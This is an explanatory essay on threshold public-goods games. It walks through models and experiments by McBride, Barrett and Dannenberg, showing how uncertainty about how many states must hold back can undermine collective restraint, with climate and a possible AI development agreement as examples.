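# Uncertainty about how many participants are needed and the collapse of collective restraint

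## What does it mean for restraint to need a minimum number of participants?

Restraint means forgoing something valuable, such as a new weapon or a more capable AI system, to lower a risk everyone shares. Some of these risks fall a little with each party that holds back, while others barely change until enough parties do, and then drop sharply or vanish. The participation threshold is the smallest number of participants, or the smallest amount of restraint, that averts the harm. Economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) gives several examples. Once the debris in low Earth orbit passes a critical volume, one more collision can set off a cascade that makes orbital space unusable. A fish species goes extinct if its stock falls below a minimum viable population. The paper's main subject is the climate, where governments fear crossing a threshold of warming.

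Governments often do not know where such a threshold lies, a problem economists call threshold uncertainty. A good deal of theory and laboratory evidence, much of it prompted by climate change, indicates that this uncertainty can wreck cooperation that would otherwise be fairly easy. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) summarises experiments in which groups coordinated well when they knew the threshold and almost always failed when they did not.

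The same could happen to an agreement on AI. If a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe far beyond the state that built it, a state that holds back protects itself only if enough others do too. Nobody knows how many are enough. It might take only the few states with the most advanced developers, or every state that can assemble the computing power, and the number may change as the technology gets cheaper. Climate scientists can give ranges for some of their thresholds, but there is no agreed range of that kind for AI. A government that cannot tell whether its participation would make any difference may have less reason to take part. If so, it matters whether a treaty's rules could provide some of the certainty that science does not.

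### Five states, three of which must hold back

Suppose that five states can each develop the same dangerous technology. Unless at least three of them hold back, a disaster follows and each of the five loses 10 units. A state that holds back loses 3 units, in income or military advantage, whether or not the disaster happens. All five know these numbers and decide at the same moment.

Write c for the cost of taking part and v for what a participant loses if the harm occurs. The cost-to-stake ratio, c/v, is then 0.3. A state's total loss depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four hold back:

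| | None or one of the others holds back | Exactly two others hold back | Three or four others hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| The state does not | 10 | 10 | 0 |

McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, labels these columns "lost cause", "pivotal" and "redundant". A participant is pivotal when its choice decides whether the group meets the threshold, which happens only in the middle column. Restraint costs 3 in every column and saves 10 in the middle one alone. So a state that is unsure which column it is in should hold back if 10 times its probability of being pivotal comes to at least 3. In general the condition is

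Pr(pivotal) ≥ c/v.

When the states know the threshold and correctly foresee one another's choices, this probability is simply 0 or 1.

The usual way to predict what the five states will do is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state gains by changing its own choice alone. If nobody holds back, a single state that switched would lose 3 and suffer the disaster anyway, so nobody switches, and this is an equilibrium. If one state holds back, it loses 3 without preventing the disaster and would do better to stop. If two hold back, each of the other three would rather join and lose 3 than stay out and lose 10. If three hold back, none of them wants to leave, since it would then lose 10 rather than 3, and neither of the other two wants to join, since both are already safe. If four or five hold back, any one of them could leave and avoid losing 3 without causing the disaster.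 There are therefore two kinds of equilibrium, one with no restraint at all and one with exactly three participants.

The three participants need no court or police force to stop them from leaving, because each knows that if it alone left, the disaster would come back. Barrett reaches the same conclusion about treaties. If countries know the threshold, and the loss from crossing it vastly exceeds the cost of avoiding it, a treaty only has to steer them to the better equilibrium. In the five-state game, it is enough that c is smaller than v. The condition is more demanding in Barrett's model, where countries choose how far to cut emissions, at a rising cost.

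*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) introduced this participation game with a known threshold. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it. In the game, each player may make one fixed contribution, and the good is provided only if enough players contribute. For the five states, the good is the absence of disaster and the contribution is restraint.

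Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied a version with refunds, in which contributors get their money back if too few come forward. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015) explain in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* that universal abstention is still a Nash equilibrium under this rule, but a fragile one, because a player who offers to contribute alone no longer loses anything. Every equilibrium in which any player who switched would lose now has exactly the required number of participants. A refund is harder to imagine for restraint, since a state cannot easily recover the time it lost by holding back.

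### The contrast with a prisoner's dilemma

If there is no threshold, each act of restraint might instead lower every state's loss from the harm by 2, starting from 10, while a state that holds back still loses 3 by doing so. If none of the five states holds back, each loses 10. If all five do, the harm disappears and each loses only 3. But however many others hold back, a state that joins them loses 3 to reduce its own loss from the harm by 2, so it does better by going ahead. All five therefore go ahead, and each loses 10.

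This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Its only equilibrium is for no one to cooperate. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) stress that the threshold version is very different because it has a "plethora" of equilibria. The threshold makes this difference because the one act of restraint that completes the group brings the whole benefit of 10, whereas without a threshold a state's own restraint is never worth more than 2 to it.

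In a coordination game, each party wants to cooperate if it expects enough others to do so. Barrett's argument depends on whether states are in such a game. International treaties have weak means of enforcement, so they are bad at making states act against their own interest. They are much better at helping states know what to expect of one another, and in a coordination game that may be enough.

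The five-state game fits the description imperfectly. A state wants to hold back if it expects exactly two others to, but not if it expects three. Each additional participant always strengthens the case for joining only when all five must take part. In that version, which game theorists call the Stag Hunt, no state can stay out without making restraint fail. With a threshold of three, the states have to coordinate, but they may also disagree over which two can stay out.

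### Who are the three?

Five states can form ten different groups of three, and each group is a separate equilibrium. All ten are equally good for the five states as a whole, with a total loss of 9, but each state prefers a group that excludes it, because a participant loses 3 and an outsider loses nothing. Dufwenberg and Patel illustrate the problem with an email from a manager who must nominate exactly two members of staff as union representatives. Everyone wants to be represented but would prefer that two colleagues volunteered.

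States have more options than the staff do. One of the five might announce early that it will never take part, hoping to leave the burden to the others. A participant might also doubt that its departure would cause the disaster, because each outsider would rather take its place than let the disaster happen. The test for a Nash equilibrium holds everyone else's choices fixed, but governments may reasonably expect others to respond.

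If the five cannot settle on a list, each may hold back only with some probability, p. For a state to be willing to leave its choice to chance, its probability of being pivotal must equal the cost-to-stake ratio:

6p²(1 − p)² = 0.3.

The left side of the equation is the chance that exactly two of the other four states hold back. The better of the two solutions is p ≈ 0.66. At least three states then hold back about 78 percent of the time, and each state's expected loss is about 4.1. A participant loses only 3 when the list is settled, so even the states that would end up on the list should prefer to have one.

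Experiments with known thresholds suggest that having a list of who will contribute matters a great deal. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) let some groups talk before deciding. Those groups worked out exactly how many contributors they needed and who they would be, and they always succeeded. Groups that could not talk failed 35 percent of the time, and slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than they needed. Van de Kragt and colleagues attribute the difference to each person on the list being critical to the result and knowing it. Bolle and Spiller reshuffled their groups of four after every round, which made it hard to settle on a list. Their statistical model attributed 49 percent of play to the best of the equilibria in which all players follow the same strategy, and none to the equilibrium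 that maximises the group's income.

### Joining, or choosing how much to give

So far, each state has chosen only whether to take part. In the other common form of the model, each party chooses how much to contribute, and the group succeeds if the total reaches the threshold. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, argues that the yes-or-no form better represents decisions to take part, and that the other form better represents contributions of money. Joining a treaty looks like a yes-or-no decision, while choosing how deeply to cut emissions, or how strict a limit to accept on the training of AI systems, looks more like choosing how much to contribute.

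In most experiments, players choose how much to give. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) uses a typical design. Each of six players starts with €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever money they have left; otherwise they lose 90 percent of it. In one equilibrium nobody gives anything, and in all the others contributions total exactly €120. The players can reach that total by giving €20 each or in very many other ways, so they may quarrel over shares much as the five states quarrel over who takes part.

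Barrett used an earlier version of this game to show why a country would stay in a treaty. For simplicity, he let the players contribute once, in any amount. If all six have joined and one then leaves, the remaining five do best to contribute €84 between them. The one that left must then either add the missing €36 or face the likely loss of its money. Either choice leaves it with €4 on average, compared with the €20 it would have kept by staying.

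Taking less from a shared resource is closer to restraint than paying into an account is. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022), six participants decide how much to take from a resource that collapses if they take too much in total. The temptation is similar to that of paying less into an account, since a player gains by taking more but puts everyone at risk.

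### What the states may not know

The five states in the example knew everything except, perhaps, one another's intentions. Real governments know much less, and it matters a good deal which facts they lack.

Impact uncertainty means not knowing how bad the harm will be if the group misses the threshold. Suppose each state would lose either 5 or 15 in the disaster, with equal probability. A pivotal state still compares a certain cost of 3 with an expected loss of 10, so it stays in. A state that especially fears large losses has, if anything, more reason to stay. Barrett's climate model, which also assumes that countries care only about average losses, gives the same result. Threshold uncertainty is more troublesome because it affects whether a state is pivotal at all.

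A group may also know how much restraint it needs but not by when. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, studied this with the six-player game. Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. Others knew only that it would last ten on average and that it might stop after round eight or, in another version, after round six. Players who did not know the deadline gave earlier and shared the burden less equally. Groups seemed to succeed less often only when the deadline was most uncertain.

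States may also be unsure what the others will do. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues call this strategic uncertainty, as distinct from structural uncertainty, which concerns the threshold itself. Strategic uncertainty can arise even when everyone knows the threshold, for instance because a state cannot judge how much its rivals would lose through restraint or how much they fear the disaster. Talking may reduce this uncertainty, but the five states cannot discover the threshold merely by telling one another their plans.

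People who do not know the threshold may still know the probability of each possible threshold. Economists often call this risk, and they call it ambiguity when the probabilities are also unknown. McBride concedes that "risk" would be the stricter word for his own games, in which players know the probabilities, but keeps "uncertainty" because earlier writers used it. Threshold uncertainty therefore covers both risk and ambiguity.

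Dannenberg and colleagues compared the two cases in an experiment. They drew a ball from a bag to choose one of thirteen possible thresholds, from €0 to €240 in steps of €20. In the risk version, the players knew that the bag held four balls for each threshold. In the ambiguity version, one participant, alone in another room and unaware of the purpose, had divided the 52 balls among the thresholds however they liked, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the division. Real climate thresholds are probably closer to the ambiguity version, since scientists are unsure even of the ranges. The number of states whose restraint would avert an AI catastrophe seems even more ambiguous, because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds.

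## Why would a state stay out when the number needed is unknown?

Suppose the five states no longer know that three of them must hold back, only how likely each possible number is. A state deciding whether to join faces the same three situations as before, but which one it is in now depends on the threshold as well as on what the other states do. When two others hold back, its own restraint is pivotal if the threshold is three, futile if it is four or five, and redundant if it is one or two.

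As McBride shows, a state should still join if its probability of being pivotal is at least c/v. But that probability, which was either 0 or 1 when the number needed was known, now usually lies in between, and it can fall below c/v even if every state knows exactly what the others will do.

### Four participants, or none

Write f(x) for the probability that the threshold is exactly x. In an equilibrium with x participants, each of them sees x − 1 others holding back, so it is pivotal with probability f(x). Each outsider sees x others holding back, so it would be pivotal with probability f(x + 1). The participants want to stay in and the outsiders want to stay out if

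f(x) ≥ c/v and f(x + 1) < c/v.

When no state or every state joins, only one half of the condition applies. Every state staying out is an equilibrium if f(1) is below c/v, and every state joining is an equilibrium if f(n) is at least c/v, where n is the number of states.

McBride applies this to five players and three cases. In the first, the threshold is exactly 3. In the second, it is 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and in the third, it is any whole number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. The average threshold is 3 in every case, so only the spread differs. The table gives the largest number of participants that an equilibrium can support.

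| Cost-to-stake ratio, c/v | Threshold exactly 3 | Threshold 2 to 4 | Threshold 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If each state loses 10 in the disaster, then a state that holds back gives up 4.5, 3 and 1.5 in the three rows, from top to bottom. In the top row, a little uncertainty is enough to end all restraint, because a state has at most a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. Holding back therefore saves it at most 3.3 on average, which is less than the 4.5 it gives up.

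The middle row is the original example, where restraint costs 3. When the threshold may be 2, 3 or 4, a state that sees three others holding back has a one-in-three chance of being the fourth state needed. Joining saves it 3.3 on average, slightly more than the cost, so it joins. The fifth state stays out because four are always enough. When the threshold may be anything from 1 to 5, the chance that one state's restraint decides the outcome falls to one in five and the average saving to 2, so all five states go ahead.

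In the bottom row, restraint costs only 1.5, less than the average saving of 2, and all five states participate even under the widest uncertainty. Each would do so even if it expected to be the only one, because there is a one-in-five chance that a single participant is enough. Universal abstention is therefore not an equilibrium in that case. It is an equilibrium everywhere else in the table, because a lone participant either cannot reach the threshold or is too unlikely to reach it.

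The collapse in the middle row has the same structure as the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which had no threshold. With thresholds from 1 to 5, each additional participant lowers the probability of disaster by one fifth. This reduces every state's expected loss by 2 but costs the participant 3, as in the earlier game. The disaster still has a sharp threshold, but because it could lie anywhere in that range, the states' incentives are the same as if harm fell steadily with each act of restraint. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) offer a similar intuition, that someone who does not know the threshold can only shift the probability of success at the margin, which makes it more tempting to leave the effort to others.

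Throughout the table, if m thresholds are equally likely, a state is pivotal with a probability of at most 1/m, so no state holds back unless m is at most v/c. When that condition holds, participation extends to the top of the range. Widening the range therefore adds participants until m exceeds v/c, after which there are none. A comparable limit, the dividing line, exists when parties choose how much to contribute instead of whether to join. Uncertainty thus lowers participation when the stakes are modest compared with the cost, and raises it when they are high. For a technology such as AI, the effect would depend largely on how large a loss governments expect.

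### Why high stakes reverse the effect

The reversal does not require every threshold to be equally likely. In the 2004 working paper, McBride proves a version of it for single-peaked distributions, in which the probability rises to a most likely threshold and then falls. With such a distribution, any equilibrium with participants lies at or beyond the peak, at the point where f drops below c/v. Widening the distribution without changing its average moves probability from the middle to the extremes. If c/v is low, participation stops in the upper tail, so a fatter tail increases participation. If c/v is high, f exceeds it only near the peak, so lowering the peak may leave no participants.

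When the cost-to-stake ratio is at or below a certain level, widening the uncertainty never reduces participation. If the widening also lowers the peak of the distribution, there is a second level above which it never increases participation. Between the two levels, the effect can go either way. The proof assumes that universal restraint would certainly be enough, but McBride notes a weaker condition is sufficient, namely that enough of the probability added at the upper end falls on thresholds the group can reach. Some such condition is needed because a growing chance that even universal restraint would fail gives no state a reason to join.

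The rule also assumes that states care only about their average losses. For a cautious state, the worst outcome is to restrain itself and still suffer the disaster. McBride therefore expects risk-averse states to worry more about joining an effort that will fail and less about being redundant. To join, a cautious state needs a higher chance of being pivotal when few others have joined, and a lower chance when many have. The reversal still occurs in a modified form, but an agreement among cautious states would be harder to start.

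### More participants, but not always a better outcome

Participation can rise just because states are guarding against the chance that the threshold is high. In the example where each state that exercises restraint loses 3, three of the five states do so if they know that the threshold is 3, and the total loss is 9. If the threshold may be 2, 3 or 4, four states exercise restraint and the total loss is 12. They avert the disaster for certain in both cases, but in the second case, on average, one of the four was not needed.

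Participation can also stop too early, because each state weighs the cost of joining against only its own benefit, although its restraint protects all n states. McBride shows that an equilibrium with x participants is inefficient if f(x + 1) lies between c/(nv) and c/v, because the expected benefit of one more state joining would then exceed the cost for the group as a whole but not for that state.

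This can happen even when the stakes are very high. In one of McBride's examples, the threshold is 1 with a probability of 54 percent, and 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 13, 12, 11 and 10 percent. The cost-to-stake ratio is 0.14, so each state would lose about seven times as much from the disaster as from restraint. If each state's loss from the disaster is 10, a second participant would give up 1.4 to lower its own expected loss by 1.3, so it stays out. Only one state holds back, and the chance of disaster is 46 percent. The five states can expect to lose 24.4 in total, compared with 7 if all of them held back.

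Because of this gap between private and shared benefit, more uncertainty sometimes leaves the group better off. Suppose each state that joins in restraint loses 1.5, and the threshold is 3 with a probability of 80 percent, or 2 or 4 with a probability of 10 percent each. Three states join. A fourth would save the group 5 on average but itself only 1, less than the 1.5 it would lose by joining, so it stays out and the total expected loss is 9.5. If the three thresholds become equally likely, the fourth state joins, the risk of falling short disappears and the total loss falls to 6. If the states knew that the threshold was 3, they would lose only 4.5 in total. In the version published in 2006, McBride concludes that neither participation nor welfare consistently rises or falls as uncertainty grows.

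Economists had found the inefficiency earlier. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, studied public goods that a group provides either in full or not at all. It was already known that if everyone knows what such a good costs, players provide it efficiently in the best equilibria. Once the cost is uncertain, they often provide too little in every Nash equilibrium. For some distributions this happens with arbitrarily little uncertainty, and with enough uncertainty it always happens. Suleiman (1997), in *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty*, also treated the threshold as a random variable with known probabilities. He compared three accounts of how people decide what to give, one based on each person's subjective expected value, one cooperative and one strategic, and worked out their predictions when all thresholds in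 a range are equally likely. In McBride's reading of both papers, waste arises because contributions may fall short of the threshold, or may exceed it and achieve nothing extra. McBride then showed how much the size of the stakes matters.

### If nobody can settle on a list

The equilibria in the table assume that each state knows whether it is a participant. When the threshold was known, states that could not agree on who would participate could still each hold back with some probability, and they usually averted the disaster. Uncertainty about the threshold can remove this fallback.

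If the threshold is 2, 3 or 4, and every other state holds back with probability p, a state is pivotal with probability

(1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴) / 3.

The numerator is the chance that one, two or three of the other four states hold back. The fraction is largest when p is one half, where it is about 0.29. That is below the cost-to-stake ratio of 0.3, so no value of p makes a state willing to take part. In the only equilibrium where all five states behave alike, none takes part. The table's rise from three participants to four therefore depends on the states knowing which four will take part. If they cannot agree on that, the same increase in uncertainty ends all restraint.

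With a ratio of 0.15, a list matters less. The better of these equilibria averages about 4.0 participants when the threshold is exactly 3, about 4.3 when it could be anywhere from 2 to 4, and 5 when it could be anywhere from 1 to 5. McBride argues that the reversal generally also holds in stable equilibria of this kind, where a small change in everyone's behaviour tends to correct itself.

In McBride's example with the long tail of unlikely thresholds, however, the states do better without a list. Each then participates with a probability of roughly one half, so two or three participate on average instead of one, and the total expected loss falls from 24.4 to about 17.

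### When assurances make no difference

States that know nothing about the threshold might treat every number from 0 to N as equally likely, where N is the number of states and a threshold of 0 means that no restraint is necessary. A state that sees k others holding back is pivotal only if the threshold is exactly k + 1, which has probability 1/(N + 1). This probability doesn't depend on k, so it is the same whatever the state believes about how many others are holding back.

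Even a fully credible promise from another state then leaves the incentive to join unchanged. For a state deciding whether to join, one more participant lowers the chance that restraint will fail even with its help, but raises by the same amount the chance that restraint will succeed without it. Barrett argued for treaties on the grounds that they help states know what to expect of one another, and that this knowledge can be enough in a coordination game. Here the knowledge has no effect on a state that compares only its own expected costs and benefits, because its preference for holding back or going ahead is the same whatever the others do.

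Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, calculate how great the danger must be for cooperation to win. They built their model mainly to study whether people would pay to learn the threshold, but they first solve it without that option. Each member of a group of N can give up a fraction c of its wealth to cooperate. If too few cooperate, every member loses its wealth with probability r. Cooperating changes the outcome with probability 1/(N + 1), so it is worthwhile if r/(N + 1) is at least c. The critical risk is therefore

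r* = (N + 1)c.

For a group of eight in which cooperation costs a tenth of each member's wealth, the critical risk is a 90 percent chance of ruin if cooperation fails. Every member does better by cooperating when the risk is higher than that and by refusing when it is lower. At exactly 90 percent members do equally well either way, so any level of cooperation is an equilibrium. The critical risk rises with the size of the group. For ten members facing the same cost it would be 110 percent, which is impossible, so nobody would cooperate even if failure meant certain ruin.

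A flat distribution over all possible thresholds is an extreme case. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also tried distributions that favour middling, high or low thresholds, in a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. At a risk of 0.9, when middling or high thresholds were more likely, the population could settle on either no cooperation or substantial cooperation, depending on where it started, so expectations about others matter again. When low thresholds were more likely, full defection was unstable and some cooperation emerged, though less than would have been best for the group. In general, a state that sees k others holding back is pivotal with probability f(k + 1), so assurances can change its mind only if it thinks some thresholds are more likely than others.

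Refunds do not solve the problem either. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009) studies contributors who each know only how much they themselves value the good, may give any amount, and get their money back if the total falls short. When all possible costs of the good, from zero up to some maximum, are equally likely, the only equilibrium is always inefficient. Assurances that others will give more even do some harm in this model. A contributor who expects the others to give one unit more will give half a unit less, because its own contribution is less likely to be refunded.

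### What students did when the threshold became less certain

McBride tested the predicted reversal with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in an experiment published in 2010. It was the first to vary both the uncertainty and the value of success. The fourteen sessions each had 25 or 30 students, and nearly all lasted thirty rounds. Every round, a computer randomly sorted the students into groups of five and gave each of them one token to keep or spend. If enough members of a group spent their tokens, all five received a reward of 3 tokens in one session and 6 tokens in the other thirteen, so the cost-to-stake ratio was one third or one sixth. The students could not talk to one another, but they knew whether the threshold was exactly 3, between 2 and 4, or between 1 and 5.

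Before each choice the students also estimated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or all four of the others would spend, and they earned more for accurate estimates. McBride used the estimates to calculate how likely each student thought their own token was to be pivotal. He never asked them directly because the question might have suggested that they ought to care about being pivotal.

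The table compares the predicted number of contributors per group with the average from the eighth round on, when the students had some experience of the game.

| | Threshold exactly 3 | Threshold 2 to 4 | Threshold 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 3, predicted | 3 | not tested | 0 |
| Reward of 3, observed | 2.67 | not tested | 2.30 |
| Reward of 6, predicted | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reward of 6, observed | 3.43 | 3.45 | 3.56 |

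Average contributions moved in the predicted directions, but only slightly. With the low reward, the widest uncertainty was predicted to end all contributions but reduced them by only about a seventh. With the high reward, it was predicted to add two contributors per group but added only about an eighth of one on average. The students could not settle on who would contribute, because their groups changed every round. Predictions that allow for this are not much closer, at about 3.9, 4.2 and 5 contributors per group with the high reward.

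The statistical support is also modest. McBride calls the difference at the low reward weakly significant and the difference between the two extremes at the high reward moderately significant. His test probably overstates the evidence, because it counts every choice as a separate observation although each student made about thirty.

In seven sessions the range of thresholds changed halfway through, so the same students can be compared under both conditions. Contributions moved as predicted in four of these sessions and in the opposite direction in three. Three of the high-reward sessions began with a threshold of exactly 3 and then switched to the range from 1 to 5. Average contributions rose from 3.67 to 3.75 in one, but fell from 3.54 to 3.44 in another and from 3.19 to 2.88 in the third. These sessions give little reason to think that uncertainty reliably raises contributions when the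 reward is high.

About 65 percent of all choices fit the rule that a person should contribute if the probability of being pivotal is at least c/v, compared with about half if students had tossed a coin. The range from 1 to 5 is the clearest test, because a student's chance of being pivotal was then one in five whatever they believed about the others. Under the rule, nobody should have spent a token when the reward was low, and everybody should have when it was high. Students actually spent half of their tokens with the low reward and 70 percent with the high reward.

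Students contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be pivotal, but their response was much more gradual than the rule requires. They contributed a little less than half the time when their perceived chance of being pivotal was far below the cut-off, c/v, and about three quarters of the time when it was far above. McBride thinks this gradual response may explain why the reversal was so weak. Under the widest uncertainty with the high reward, the chance of being pivotal was one fifth, barely above the cut-off of one sixth. When the threshold was exactly 3, many students put the chance that exactly two others would contribute well above one fifth. People who respond to how far they are above the cut-off, not just whether they are above it, will contribute more when they know the threshold, even if the stakes are high. McBride therefore suspects that high stakes make up for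 uncertainty only when the uncertainty is small.

The students also worried less that their contribution would be redundant than that the group would fail despite it. They may have been averse to risk, or may have wanted the group to succeed whether or not their own token was decisive. In preliminary estimates, a model that allowed for risk aversion and a general tendency to cooperate correctly predicted about 90 percent of choices.

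## How much uncertainty can an agreement survive?

In McBride's game each state either takes part or stays out, but governments usually negotiate over how much each of them will do. For this case, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive a limit they call the dividing line. If the range of possible thresholds is wider than this limit, full restraint is no longer a Nash equilibrium. The limit can be tight. With the numbers they chose, an agreement can hold if the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155 units of restraint, but not if it could be anywhere from 140 to 160.

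### Cheap and expensive restraint

The model has N identical countries, each of which can use two kinds of restraint. Cheap restraint costs cA per unit, and each country can supply at most qA units of it. Expensive restraint costs cB per unit. For the climate, cheap restraint stands for ordinary cuts in emissions and expensive restraint for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each unit of either kind gives every country a small benefit, b, because it slows gradual warming. If total restraint, Q, falls short of the threshold, every country loses X.

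The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax. Disaster is therefore certain if Q is below Qmin and impossible if Q is above Qmax. In between,

Pr(disaster) = (Qmax − Q) / (Qmax − Qmin).

Barrett and Dannenberg also assume that cheap restraint alone never takes the countries past Qmin, and that

cB > bN > cA > b.

A cheap unit costs a country more than the country itself gets back, but less than all the countries get back together. Without a threshold, the countries would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over the cheap units. An expensive unit costs more than even the whole group gets back, so without a threshold and the danger of disaster, nobody would have a reason to supply one.

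The numbers are in euros because the model was also used in an experiment. Each of the ten countries can supply ten cheap units at €0.10 apiece and ten expensive units at €1 apiece. The benefit b is €0.05 and the loss X is €15.

### What is best for the group

If every country supplies all its cheap restraint, the total is N·qA, or 100 units. To be certain of safety, the countries must add Qmax − N·qA expensive units. Each of these costs cB but returns b to all N countries, so its net cost to the group is cB − bN. Safety saves the group XN. Full restraint is therefore best for the group if

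XN ≥ (cB − bN)(Qmax − N·qA).

With the numbers above, each expensive unit costs the group a net €0.50 and the disaster costs it €150, so the group should be willing to add up to 300 expensive units. The ten countries can supply only 100, so they should choose complete safety whenever they can reach it. They have no reason to stop partway and accept some risk. If one expensive unit inside the range is worth its cost, they all are, because each lowers the chance of disaster by the same amount.

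Suppose the threshold lies between 140 and 160 and each country supplies 16 units. Each pays €7, gains €8 from slower warming and avoids the disaster, so it ends up €1 ahead. If nobody does anything, each loses €15.

### What is best for each country

A country that withdraws one expensive unit saves cB and gives up its own benefit b, so it gains €0.95. But it also raises the chance of disaster by 1/(Qmax − Qmin), which adds X/(Qmax − Qmin) to its expected loss. No country gains by withdrawing a unit if

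X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

The range can be no wider than X/(cB − b). Here that dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 units. The table applies this test to the four ranges that Barrett and Dannenberg used, each with an average of 150.

| Possible thresholds | Gain to a country from withdrawing one unit | Rise in its own expected loss | Rise in the expected loss of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €0.95 | €1.50 | €15.00 |
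| 140 to 160 | €0.95 | €0.75 | €7.50 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.95 | €0.50 | €5.00 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.95 | €0.15 | €1.50 |

In the top row, a country that withdraws a unit loses more than it gains. In the other rows, the country gains overall, but the group would always be worse off because it saves only €0.50 on each unit withdrawn.

Cooperation then collapses. When the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a country that withdraws all six of its expensive units gains €1.20 and costs each of the other nine €4.80. All ten countries have this incentive, and once they have all withdrawn their expensive units, the total is down to 100 units and disaster is certain. The cheap units can no longer help prevent it, and each costs its supplier €0.10 but returns only €0.05, so the countries withdraw those too. Each country loses €15, although all of them would have preferred the agreement.

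Inside the dividing line, the countries are in a coordination game. Doing nothing is still an equilibrium, because a single country can supply at most 20 units and can't reach the range alone. The countries have to coordinate on the better of the two equilibria, but once they do, no country gains by leaving it. Outside the line, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The two conditions are far apart because each country counts only its own loss, as in McBride's model. For the group, an expensive unit inside the range is worth its cost as long as the range is no wider than XN/(cB − bN), or 300 units, which is 19 times the dividing line. Part of the gap arises because each country also counts only its own benefit from slower warming.

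The dividing line does not depend on the number of countries, N. But more countries may well need more restraint in total, so the same 15.8 units would be a smaller share of the total. If ten countries need about 150 units, the tolerable range is 11 percent of the total. If five similar countries need about 75, it is 21 percent. A large agreement may therefore require proportionally better knowledge of the threshold than a small one.

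Barrett and Dannenberg give a rough climate example. One widely discussed estimate put the threshold for losing the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If the group's condition is the only one that holds, countries would do best collectively by staying at 350, but acting separately they would let concentrations rise past 550.

### The same rule as before, and one more test

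The condition on a single country is the rule f ≥ c/v from the five-state game, applied to one unit of restraint instead of one participant. The cost c is now €0.95, the net cost of an expensive unit, and v is the €15 at stake, so the ratio is 0.063. A unit inside the range is pivotal with probability 1/(Qmax − Qmin). This probability is 0.10 when the range is 10 units wide, which is above the ratio, but only 0.05 when the range is 20 units wide, which is below it.

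Uncertainty also raises restraint up to a point, as it did in McBride's model. In the better equilibrium, countries that know the threshold is 150 supply 150 units. If it may be anywhere from 145 to 155, they supply 155 to be safe. They would supply about 158 at the dividing line and nothing just beyond it.

Withdrawing one unit is not the only way to cheat, however. If the countries know the threshold exactly, the range has no width and the condition above holds for any loss, however small. Yet a country might still prefer to drop out altogether. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, give the condition that rules this out when the threshold is Q:

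X ≥ (cB − b)Q/N − (cB − cA)qA.

With a threshold of 150, a country that drops out saves €5.25 by not contributing its five expensive and ten cheap units. It stays in if the disaster would cost it €15. If the disaster would cost it less than €5.25, it drops out, so knowing the threshold would not be enough to sustain an agreement to avert a minor harm.

### Not knowing how bad the disaster would be

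In the 2012 paper, Barrett and Dannenberg also made the loss uncertain, with every value from €10 to €20 equally likely. As in the five-state game, only the average matters. A country that withdraws a unit still raises the chance of disaster by the same amount, so the average of X replaces X in the conditions, and the dividing line stays at 15.8.

Barrett gives the Millennium Bug as an example of a known threshold with an unknown impact. People knew the date on which computers might fail but not how much damage would follow.

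An agreement can survive less uncertainty about the threshold when the average loss is lower. If governments come to believe there is a 40 percent chance that missing the threshold would do no harm, the expected loss drops from €15 to €9 and the dividing line from 15.8 to 9.5, so even a range of 145 to 155 is too wide. Doubt about whether the danger is real can therefore destroy an agreement that would survive any amount of doubt about the size of the loss, as long as the average stayed the same.

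Learning the size of the loss can also matter. If the countries learned that the loss was €20, the dividing line would move to about 21, and an agreement could hold with a range of 140 to 160. If the loss were €10, the line would be 10.5, just enough for an agreement to hold with a range of 145 to 155.

The argument relies on an average loss, but Barrett notes that no average exists for some distributions with very large possible losses. The argument also assumes that the size of the loss is unrelated to the threshold. If the disaster would be milder when the threshold is high, a country would have less reason to supply the last few units.

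### When can a treaty bring countries together?

In Barrett's 2013 model, each further unit of restraint costs more than the one before, instead of there being a cheap kind and an expensive kind. His main example has 20 countries. Supplying q units costs a country q²/2, and every unit gives each country a benefit of 1. If the countries ignored the disaster and considered only gradual warming, each would supply 1 unit acting alone. Acting together, each would supply 20, for a total of 400. They need 600, or 30 each, to avert the disaster.

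If the countries know this, avoiding the disaster is best for the group when each country would lose at least 50 from it. But a country that expects the others to supply 30 units each will supply 30 itself only if it would lose at least 420.5 from the disaster.

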